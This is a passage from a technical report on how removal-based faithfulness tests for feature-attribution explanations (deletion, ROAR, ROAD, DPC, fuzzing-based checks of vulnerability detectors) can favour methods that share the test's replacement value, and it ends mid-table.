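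Testing every pair of removal strategies, one for the attribution and one for the evaluation, quickly becomes impractical. Three options for each of a strategy's three parts make 27 strategies and 729 pairs. Starting with a fully matched pair and changing one part at a time requires fewer tests.

Blücher and colleagues provide some guidance on where to start by measuring how much each choice changed the average score under random removal. The typical variation was 0.188 for the replacement, 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. They also found that the choices interact. Simple replacements such as the average colour preserved more of the prediction when the patches were large, while inpainting and the diffusion model did better with small patches. Changing one choice at a time would miss these interactions.

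### Which replacements to include

An average over tests depends on which tests it includes. Suppose the researcher adds a third test to the two-feature example, with replacement values so close to zero that it gives the same results as the zero test. The explanation with zeros now has rescaled scores of 1, −1 and 1, which average 0.33, and the other explanation averages −0.33. The new test breaks the tie between the two explanations, although it adds no information.

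Choosing replacements of different types reduces this risk. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement. Their replacements fall into four groups: random noise, single values such as zero or the median, local changes such as shuffling nearby pixels, and changes that preserve part of the image's frequency spectrum. Taking one replacement from each group would prevent three versions of a constant colour from dominating the average.

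An evaluator who can choose how pixels are removed can also choose which attribution method scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared LRP, plain gradients and KernelSHAP on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using a score where lower is better. When uniform noise replaced the pixels, plain gradients scored best (20.23) and LRP worst (25.19), but when the pixels were blurred instead, LRP scored best (19.31).

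They then searched 18 common settings for the one that most favoured a chosen method. The settings combined three replacements, three numbers of pixels removed at each step, and a choice of whether to normalise the relevance scores. On a set of small chest X-rays, each of the three methods came first under at least one setting, but KernelSHAP never came first on MNIST or ImageNet.

Some changes in score look larger than they are because the published scores evidently add up the model's outputs over all steps. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86 under the most favourable settings, but removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 28 halves the number of steps and so roughly halves the sum. The rescaling would cancel this effect, because it divides one sum by another over the same number of steps.

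Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks, which makes it harder to benefit from a single favourable setting. They acknowledge that the result depends on which settings and methods are included, and that a poor selection could make manipulation easier. The average also combines matching and non-matching tests, so a method that matches many of the chosen replacements would still have an advantage.

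### Keeping one replacement unused

A stable ranking can be misleading if an explanation method learns from the test. Ra-NEM, introduced by Møller and colleagues, trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image. During training, it keeps the top k pixels, replaces the others, and adjusts the ranking so the classifier retains its original prediction. The value of k varies at random, and for each image the replacement is zeros, a blurred version of the image or random noise.

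The network was trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve for ConvNeXt, one of the four classifiers. Higher values are better.

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

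The ranking is the same in every column, but Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements. The results on new images show that it did not merely memorise its training examples, but they don't show how it would perform with a replacement not used in training. To measure this, one could train three versions, each without one of the replacements, and test each version on the replacement left out of its training.

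Training a method on the test doesn't guarantee it the best score either. Ra-NEM was trained this way but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking for a new image without checking it against the classifier's output.

The same concern applies to ordinary tuning, and holding back one replacement until the end helps check for it. That replacement should be of a different type from the others, because a local average would be an easy test for a method tuned on blurred images.

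### What to report

These considerations lead to the following procedure:

1. State the replacement value, unit and group size used by the explanation, and state them separately for the test.
2. Before running the test, write down the replacements, the range of k and the inputs, and set one replacement aside.
3. Tune the explanation methods on other inputs, and never on the replacement set aside.
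4. Publish the whole grid, with the random and best scores for each test. Give the averages for matching and non-matching pairs separately, and separate the classes.
5. Calculate intervals by resampling the inputs and recomputing every score on the same sample.
6. Use the remaining replacement once, at the end. If two explanations change places between neutral tests or on this final test, or if the interval for their difference includes zero, report the comparison as "undecided".

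Intervals matter because many differences between explanations are small. If the difference between two explanations has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, a test with 100 images has a 95% margin of about ±0.02, so a lead of 0.01 could be due to chance. But intervals over inputs don't cover the choice of replacement. Møller and colleagues found significant differences between Ra-NEM and the other methods over 1,000 images (p < 0.001), but adding more images would not show how much of Ra-NEM's lead depends on the familiar replacements.

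The right verdict for the two-feature example is "undecided", because the ranking of the two explanations reverses when the replacement changes, so neither is better in general. If the purpose of the explanation determines the replacement, as in a credit notice that compares an applicant with borderline cases, we can still choose between them by running the test with that replacement.

Published studies already use some parts of this procedure: random orderings, searches for the best order, several replacements and paired comparisons. This report adds the separate averages for matching and non-matching pairs, the neutral tests, the reserved replacement and the rule for undecided comparisons.

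The ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, overlaps with the procedure mainly in the items on describing the explanation. Four items cover the features, the reference, the definition of an absent feature, and the path or sampling strategy. Another covers the number of samples, random seeds and variance estimates. The remaining items cover the model and its output, the method's mathematical guarantees, a check that the explanation depends on the trained model or its data, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and known causes of failure. The survey presents the list as a proposal rather than an established standard.

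The checklist doesn't include the replacement used in the faithfulness test, although the survey itself warns that insertion and deletion depend strongly on this choice. One of its examples of a complete report describes Integrated Gradients on an image classifier with a blurred image as the reference input. The example gives the amount of blur, the number of integration steps, and an insertion area of 0.74, but not the image from which insertion started. Insertion tests often start from a blurred image, so the score may come from a matching pair, but a reader can't tell.

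## Do realistic replacements or retraining make the test fair?

The crossed test measures how much an explanation gains from using the same replacement value as the test, but it does not address out-of-distribution inputs. Most replacements produce such inputs, which differ from everything in the training data, and a model's output on them may be arbitrary. The score for the original class can then fall because the altered input is unusual, even if the removed features mattered little.

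In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

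### Two separate problems

This distortion can affect every explanation, while the matching advantage helps only some. Suppose that replacing a feature lowers the score both because the model loses information and because it reacts to the replacement value itself. The table shows two features and two possible patterns of reaction.

| Feature | Fall from lost information | Total fall if the reaction is equal | Total fall if the reaction is unequal |
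|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

If the model reacts equally to the replacement values for A and B, the curve falls too fast for every explanation, but the explanation that ranks A first still scores best. If the model reacts sufficiently more strongly to the replacement for B, removing B first scores better. Occlusion with the same replacement value also measures this reaction, so it ranks B first and scores best, even though the model loses more information when A is removed.

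The matching advantage can also exist without any distortion. The output of the linear model $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ never changes erratically, and typical values are realistic, yet each version of occlusion did better on the test that used the same replacement values. A remedy for out-of-distribution inputs can therefore work and still leave the comparison between explanations unfair.

### Filling the gap with generated content

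One remedy is to replace features with something realistic. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use the image generator Stable Diffusion for this. If a classifier ranks "cat" first and "dog" second, their test tries to turn the relevant part of the picture into a dog:

1. Average the relevance scores over patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
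2. Hide the top 10% of the patches and let Stable Diffusion fill the gap, with the name of the second-ranked class as the prompt.
3. Check whether the classifier now ranks that class first. Any other result scores zero.
4. Multiply a success by a weight that compares the explanations of the old and new images.
5. Repeat with larger shares, up to 50%.

Requiring the prediction to change to a particular new class excludes many accidental changes. With the older replacements, Cohen and colleagues saw predictions unrelated to the image, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain".

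They also found that older tests often failed to distinguish established attribution methods from random maps. To measure this, they rescaled each test's scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the difference between the average attribution method's score and a random map's score. ViT is a vision transformer, and the other three models are convolutional networks.

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
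|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurred pixels | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Generated content | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The generated content gave the largest distance on the convolutional networks, but blurring gave a slightly larger one on ViT. The distance is an absolute value, so it would also be large if random maps scored better than the attribution methods.

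The weight in step 4 may account for some of the separation. It is the share of top pixels in the new image's explanation that lie in the filled area or were already top pixels for the second class. If the random control draws a new map each time, the expected weight at 10% is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, because a random pixel has a 10% chance of falling in each of the two areas. A map that always highlights the centre of the image would get a weight of 1, although it does not depend on the model. When Cohen and colleagues left out the weight, the scores of the attribution methods moved closer together.

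SmoothGrad ranked first on all the convolutional networks in the older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first in the new one. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered pixels make the older tests produce especially strange images. Averaging over patches could also explain part of the change, since it favors methods that highlight connected regions.

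In a user study with 22 participants and 656 responses, people overwhelmingly preferred the map that scored better on the new test when an older test ranked the maps differently. Participants judged how well a map fitted the image and its class, but they could not see what the network computed. Their choices are therefore evidence of plausibility only, although Cohen and colleagues also count them as evidence of faithfulness.

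Stable Diffusion could draw only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes well enough for ResNet-50 and VGG, and 704 for ViT. It also adds evidence for a new class while removing evidence for the old one, so a dog drawn over an irrelevant part of the background might change the prediction. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because, with more space, the generator often adds a second object.

An explanation could still gain an advantage by using the same generator as the test. Blücher and colleagues saw this when both the Shapley values and the test used inpainting. Several attribution methods already fill removed regions with generated content. If such a method used the test's generator, patches and prompt, and ranked groups of patches by how much the second class gained when they were replaced, it would effectively run the test in advance. Scoring one patch at a time would not guarantee the best result,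 because the test begins by replacing about 20 of 196 patches at once.

### Correcting the model's output

One can also correct the model's response to the altered input instead of making that input more realistic. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions when features are missing. In one of their examples, a classifier finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

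They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs, $p'_c$, and on complete inputs, $p_c$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

If a model predicts a tumour for 50% of complete scans but only 10% of altered ones, the bias is $0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.37$. The bias is zero if the frequencies stay the same, even if the model changes its prediction for many individual scans.

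Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its raw outputs z with $Wz + b$. The matrix W and the vector b are learned from pairs of complete and altered inputs, to make the corrected output on the altered input agree with the original prediction on the complete one. The training objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. With two classes, there are only six numbers to learn. Sridhar and colleagues found that a separate correction for each share of removed features worked better than a single correction for all of them.

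They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one of the tabular datasets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to 0.00002, while the model's built-in treatment of missing values increased it to 0.213. MCal often did better than retraining the model on altered inputs, although retraining left less bias on the brain scans. LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain-scan model also scored better on sufficiency, the test that keeps only the top features.

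This makes missingness bias look easier to fix than earlier work assumed, but it does not remove the matching advantage. Occlusion with the test's replacement has the lowest possible DA₁ on any model, including the corrected one if occlusion and the test both use it. In a simple two-class case, the correction multiplies the margin between the two raw outputs by a positive number and adds a constant, so at a fixed k it does not change the order of the explanations on any single input.

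The correction also depends on the replacement. Sridhar and colleagues fitted it to black patches in images, a placeholder word in text and average values in tables. A correction fitted to black patches may not suit blurred ones. An explanation and a test that both use black patches could therefore share the correction as well as the replacement.

For some models, the shift is correct. An Android application that requests no permissions and makes no suspicious calls is probably harmless, so a malware detector should change its prediction when every feature is set to zero. The measure would count this change as bias, and MCal would try to undo it.

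### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore changes the training data as well as the test data:

1. Compute an explanation of every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
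3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat for 30, 50, 70 and 90%.

A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 versions of attribution methods on three image datasets, training five networks for every setting. Plain gradients, their variant guided backpropagation, and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ordering. Classic SmoothGrad did worse than a single unaveraged estimate. Only two variants clearly beat the random ordering: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

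The retrained network has the same architecture as the one the explanations describe, but different weights, so it can learn to use a substitute for a removed feature. If it does, accuracy does not fall, and a correct explanation gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can keep accuracy from falling, and recommend testing several levels of removal.

They support retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which contain information about the class. They deliberately used the worst ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

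The data suggest another interpretation, because all 16 features contain the same random noise. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore relies on the uninformative features and gives them non-zero weights. The test without retraining detected this reliance, while the retrained model learned to cancel the noise using only the four informative features. Retraining correctly identified which features predict the class, but not which ones the original model used.

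Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an even simpler counterexample. Each input is two random bits, and the correct label is the first. Suppose a model uses the second bit. A correct explanation ranks the second bit first, but removing it leaves the first bit in place, so a new model can reach perfect accuracy. A fake explanation that always ranks the first bit first gets the best possible score, even though it contains no information about the model.

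DFKI makes the same distinction in its catalogue of metrics, where it says that retraining measures how informative an explanation method's chosen features are on average and does not directly assess the explanation of one input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* views ROAR more favourably, as one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness, because ROAR controls for the change in the data. That is a good reason to prefer ROAR for choosing features for a new model, but an analyst who wants to know why a detector raised an alarm needs to test that detector.

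### The shape of the removed region

ROAR can also reward an explanation for the shape of the region it highlights. Song and colleagues removed pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, neither of which used the model. One removed scattered pixels at random, and the other removed a random rectangle of the same area. These are the accuracies after retraining:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | Rectangle |
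|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle would count as a much better explanation than randomly scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the pixels around a scattered gap contain much of the lost information, while a rectangle can cover a whole bird.

Song and colleagues then smoothed real attribution maps. By the data processing inequality, an operation that uses only the map cannot add information about the model. Yet Gaussian smoothing improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the highest values to nearby pixels improved it in 74. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing brought its attribution method level with the two best methods on ROAR.

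Some of these gains could be legitimate, because smoothing can remove noise from a map and so improve its ranking, even though it adds no information. The comparison of scattered pixels and rectangles is therefore the stronger evidence of a bias, since those maps contained nothing to improve.

Using the same replacement value in the attribution method and the test should matter less in ROAR than in DA, since the retrained network can learn to ignore any constant it can recognise. Hooker and colleagues used different values for the two, with the average colour in the test and a black reference image for Integrated Gradients. Matching the shape of the removed regions can still help a method, and so could matching the whole procedure. A method that removed each feature from the dataset, retrained the model and ranked features by the fall in accuracy would choose the best feature to remove first,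 for the same reason as occlusion does, apart from random variation in training.

### When the gaps reveal the class

Retraining creates another problem because the new network can learn from the pattern of removed pixels. For example, the task might be to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A correct explanation highlights the object, but removing the object leaves a uniform patch in the same place, which still reveals the answer. The new network can therefore achieve perfect accuracy, which makes the correct explanation look useless.

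Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens with real explanations. They trained a network to classify small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset using only black-and-white masks that marked which pixels an explanation had selected. With the best masks, its accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

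Their analysis uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the altered image x′, the class C and the mask M,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask would add to the altered image. If the gaps have a recognisable colour, the image reveals the mask completely, so the third term is zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

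Rong and colleagues therefore try to make the gaps hard to recognise. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise an exact average.

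With this replacement, different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods much more similarly. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
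| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference, Rong and colleagues dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 33 seconds per explanation method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. It also uses the original model, which avoids the main objection to retraining.

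However, tests that agree can all be wrong, and ROAD still favours smooth maps. Song and colleagues found that Gaussian smoothing improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons. The way ROAD imputes pixels is probably the reason. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the method can restore a scattered pixel almost exactly, but it has to fill the middle of a large gap without any known pixels nearby.

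ROAD without retraining is still a removal test, so an explanation that uses the same imputer as the test can do better because of the match. If the test records the score for the original class, occlusion with this imputer gives the lowest possible score after one pixel is removed, averaged over the noise. That advantage would be tiny, since one imputed pixel hardly differs from the original. A method that imputes whole regions, such as SHAP with patches, could gain more. Rong and colleagues did not test for this advantage, because they did not compute the same explanation with different imputers.

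### Keeping the top features instead

Integrated Gradients did no better than random in ROAR, despite its sound theoretical basis. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attributed this to negative relevance scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores, so those with strongly negative scores remain. Such features count against the predicted class because they support another class more strongly, but they can still help a new network recognise the original class.

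A feature that supports the right class can still get a negative score. Suppose the only classes are "kite" and "parachute", and a feature raises the raw output for "kite" by 1 and for "parachute" by 2. The softmax score for "kite" falls, so the feature's relevance score is negative. The feature may well be part of the kite, and when ROAR leaves it in the image, the new network can learn from it.

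The simplest correction is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest and retraining, so that a better explanation gives higher accuracy. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they also propose retraining only the model's last layer, which turns its internal features into class scores. This version used 10% of the training images and was about 100 times faster than full retraining.

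In small experiments with 90% of the features removed, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random in ROAR. Integrated Gradients was the best of the three on one dataset and the worst on another. When the test kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients did best on all three datasets.

Cai and colleagues then tested two large ImageNet classifiers by adjusting only the last layer. The next table gives the area between two accuracy curves. One curve comes from removing the features with the lowest scores first, and the other from removing those with the largest absolute scores first. A larger area is better.

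| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs, and the smoothed version adds noise along the path. On ResNet-50, the methods with an explicit reference did best. On Swin-T, a transformer, Integrated Gradients did much worse than SmoothGrad.

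In the small experiments, Integrated Gradients had the matching advantage because the test used the method's own reference input as the replacement. Cai and colleagues defend this match. They argue that an explanation makes sense only relative to its reference, and that a different replacement can bias the evaluation. But they also treat the success of Integrated Gradients as a sign that their test works, since theory predicts that it should win. The two competing methods have no replacement to match to the test, so Integrated Gradients could have won because its explanations were better, because of the match, or both.

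The results on Swin-T show that using a reference does not guarantee success. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel along the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1, 1), with reference (0, 0), both features get a score of zero because the output stays at zero along the path. Yet changing either feature alone to zero raises the output to 1. A crossed test could measure how much the match contributes elsewhere.

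Keeping features also makes information in the mask count in the explanation's favour, instead of against it as in ROAR. In the example with the object on the left or right, a visible patch on the correct side reveals the class even if its contents are useless. An explanation method could exploit this by selecting a different corner of the image for each predicted class. Adjusting only the last layer limits what the model can learn from such patterns, but it may still learn some of them.

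### Counting the direction of the change

In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) start from a different complaint, that the ordinary removal test is unsuitable for gradients. A positive gradient means that increasing the feature would raise the score. If the feature is below the replacement value, removing it means replacing it with a higher value, so the score rises as the gradient predicts. The ordinary test counts this rise against the explanation.

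They also extend the earlier result for additive models. A method gets the best possible result on the ordinary test if its ranking stays consistent and, all along the removal path, its relevance scores add up to the exact change in the output for every set of replaced features. Integrated Gradients and DeepLift meet this condition for linear models when their reference equals the test's replacement. In the experiments, plain gradients did only slightly better than random on linear models, although a linear model's gradient describes its local behaviour perfectly.

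Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), still replaces features with zero, which is the average of the standardised data. It does not move features in the direction that the attribution indicates, but changes how the test counts the result. If replacing feature i changes its value by $\Delta x_i$ and the model's score by $\Delta f$, and the feature's relevance score is $r_i$, the test uses

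$$\operatorname{sign}(r_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i)\cdot\Delta f$$

The product is positive when the model's score moves in the direction that the gradient predicts. Take $f = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ again, but at x = (1, −2):

| Feature | Change in value | Change in output | Gradient | Directed result | Integrated Gradients | Directed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −1 | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
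| $x_2$ | +2 | +4 | 2 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

Integrated Gradients correctly gives $x_2$ a score of −4, since $x_2$ lowers the output by 4 compared with zero, but DPC counts this as a mistake. In any linear model, if the scores are gradients, the directed result is positive for every feature that affects the output. With Integrated Gradients and a zero reference, it is positive only for features whose values are above zero.

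DPC therefore moves the advantage to gradient-based explanations. The experiments tested 4,744 explanations with different settings, using linear and non-linear models on one dataset of credit records and another of skin images. On the linear models, plain gradients rose well above the other methods, while a version of SHAP based on DeepLift often did worse than random on the credit data. Iselborn and colleagues also made Integrated Gradients closer to a gradient by leaving out the multiplication by $x_i - x'_i$. On both non-linear models, the original scored better under the ordinary test and the converted version scored better under DPC, though less clearly on images.

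Iselborn and colleagues say the two tests answer different questions and recommend using both. The ordinary test compares a feature's actual value with a reference, while DPC examines what would happen if the feature increased. This division is reasonable as long as nobody uses either test to rank gradients against Integrated Gradients. To check DPC, they compared it with infidelity, an existing measure that adds small random changes to an input and compares the model's response with the one the explanation predicts. The two measures agreed moderately on all four models, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 after adjusting for their scales running in opposite directions. DPC needed about a tenth of the computing time.

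Replacing a feature with its average is still a poor fit for gradients, because gradients describe very small changes and the replacement can be a large one. The altered input can also still be out of distribution. Iselborn and colleagues suggest smaller, local changes as future work.

An explanation method can also score better if it removes features the same way the test does. For example, a method could replace each feature with zero and divide the change in the output by the change in the feature. If the test also replaces features with zero, the sign of the result would always be right for the first feature removed, even if the model's response to zero were erratic. A plain gradient could get that sign wrong if the function bends between the actual value and zero, even though the gradient describes the model correctly at the input.

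## Can evidence from outside the metric show which explanation is right?

Every test described so far uses a model's output to judge the explanation, even when the researchers retrain the model or correct its output first. In *Hunting for Truth* (2023), Ganz, Rall and colleagues object that DA uses the same network to produce the explanation and to judge it, so anything odd that the network has learned can affect both steps. Three of the four had worked on the 2021 study of graph neural networks, which used DA to compare explanations. This time they wanted evidence that was independent of the network, and they chose program crashes.

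### Judging explanations by program crashes

Their method relies on a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that bring the program closer to particular lines of code. The method has three steps:

1. Take a function from the program and keep the ten lines that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Run a directed fuzzer for an hour with those lines as its targets.
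3. Replay each crash in a debugger that stops whenever the program reaches one of the ten lines.

Ganz and colleagues compute three measures from the results:

- **Crashes per path** is the number of distinct crashes divided by the number of distinct routes through the program that the fuzzer found. The division penalises scattered lines, which make the fuzzer explore widely and find unrelated crashes.
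- **Breakpoint hits** is the share of highlighted lines that the program executes on its way to a crash.
- **Crash distance** is how long the program keeps running between a highlighted line and the crash, so a shorter distance is better.

They tested 142 vulnerable versions of three open-source C libraries, none of which was in the training data. They applied four explanation methods to the detectors Devign and ReVeal, which reached 70% and 78% accuracy. Two more detectors, LineVul and VulDeeLocator, produce their own explanations. As a control, they chose random lines from functions known to contain bugs.

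| Source of the lines | Breakpoint hits | Crash distance (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.48% | 0.084 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.06% | 0.077 |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.54% | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 10.04% | 0.088 |
| LineVul | 9.97% | 0.084 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.26% | 0.097 |
| Random lines | 8.21% | 0.124 |

Every method beat the random lines on both measures, and GNNExplainer had almost twice as many hits. Even so, about 85% of the lines it picked were not on the way to a crash.

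The results for crashes per path were less consistent. GNNExplainer did best on all three libraries with Devign, though on one of them its lead over SmoothGrad was only 2.15 to 2.14. With ReVeal, a different method came first on each library. Grad-CAM, the weakest method in the table, had the best result on Giflib, while GNNExplainer did worse than random lines on Libxml2.

Ganz and colleagues also show that explanations can speed up the fuzzer. With target lines from SmoothGrad, it reproduced one known vulnerability in under 3 minutes, compared with 13 minutes for an ordinary fuzzer. But the ordinary fuzzer had no target lines, and random lines from the same function might have saved time too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanation.

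DA, which this study measures as the drop in performance after the top ten lines are removed, ranked the methods differently. Higher is better. On ReVeal, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad had the best DA. On Devign, most values were close to zero and did not distinguish between the methods. Ganz and colleagues conclude that DA is misleading and recommend methods designed for graphs, such as GNNExplainer. Where fuzzing is impractical, they would rather inspect samples by hand than rely on DA.

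They also say that Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad selected lines unrelated to the real vulnerabilities. This is hard to reconcile with their own results, in which SmoothGrad had the shortest crash distance and the second-highest share of hits.

### A faithful explanation of a flawed detector

To explain why DA fails, Ganz and colleagues imagine a classifier that uses water to distinguish boats from cars. Removing the water lowers its performance, so an explanation that highlights water gets a good DA score. They count this against DA, because water is not part of a boat. But the classifier does rely on water, so the explanation is faithful and deserves its good score.

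The same can happen with a vulnerability detector. Assuming DA works as intended, the table shows what to expect if the detector relies on the real flaw and what to expect if it relies on an artefact of its training data.

| The detector relies on | The explanation highlights | Faithful? | DA | Crash measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The flaw | Yes | Good | Good |
| The flaw | An artefact | No | Poor | Poor |
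| An artefact | The artefact | Yes | Good | Poor |
| An artefact | The flaw | No | Poor | Good |

DA and the crash measures disagree whenever the detector relies on an artefact, even though DA measures faithfulness correctly in every row. We would therefore expect them to disagree if the test is sound and the detector is flawed. We would also expect this if the test is unsound, for example because ReVeal reacts erratically to code with ten lines missing, so we cannot tell from the crash data which is the case.

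One of the study's examples, a function in Libxml2 that joins two strings, shows the difficulty. If a string is too long, the variable that counts its characters overflows, so the program reserves too little memory and crashes when it copies the text. SmoothGrad highlighted the line that increases the count and the line that returns it. Without these two lines, ReVeal no longer classified the code as vulnerable. To test GNNExplainer's explanation, the authors removed the line that reserves the memory, and the prediction did not change.

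Ganz and colleagues say that DA wrongly favours SmoothGrad here. But the result supports SmoothGrad as an explanation of ReVeal's prediction, because that prediction depended on the lines SmoothGrad highlighted. The overflow also happens on one of those lines. The line that reserves the memory is closer to the crash, so crash distance can favour a symptom over its cause.

The objection to using the model twice has a similar weakness. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so a test of it has to use information about the model. The crash measures depend only on the program and the highlighted lines. If two detectors relied on entirely different parts of a function, the same ten lines would get the same crash score for both, although they could not explain both equally faithfully.

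Using the model twice is a problem when it creates the matching advantage, but a crossed test can measure that advantage. A test that replaces the model with a fuzzer measures something different.

The new question is still useful. Ganz and colleagues measure what they call *veracity*, or how well the highlighted lines correspond to the actual task, and argue that it matters more than DA for finding vulnerabilities. An analyst who has to repair a program may well agree. But the fuzzer cannot reach all code within an hour, and some vulnerabilities never cause a crash.

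### Comparing explanations with labelled lines of code

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, judged explanations against the lines that a dataset labels as part of a vulnerability. They applied five explanation methods to four graph-based detectors, and five methods to three detectors that read code as a sequence. Their fidelity score is the average drop in the predicted probability of a vulnerability after they alter the top-ranked tokens or blank out the top-ranked graph nodes, so higher is better.

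They compare fidelity with line coverage. If E is the set of tokens or nodes that the explanation selects, and V is the set that belongs to the labelled lines, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|E \cap V|}{|V|}$$

They compute coverage separately for the lines that trigger the vulnerability and the lines that a programmer changes to fix it. The two sets can have no lines in common. In one of their example programs, three lines create and fill a buffer with room for 50 characters, and a later `memmove` reads too much from it. The `memmove` line is the trigger, while the fix changes the three earlier lines. An explanation that lists only those three lines covers all of the fix and none of the trigger.

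The repaired program contains the same `memmove` line, so a detector that can tell the two versions apart must use at least one of the other three lines. A faithful explanation of an accurate detector could therefore score zero for triggering lines.

When Cheng and colleagues used GNNExplainer on the detector IVDetect and a standard collection of test programs, they obtained these ranges:

| Measure | Range |
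|---|---|
| Fidelity | 74–92% |
| Coverage of triggering lines | 7–64% |
| Coverage of fixing lines | 18–66% |

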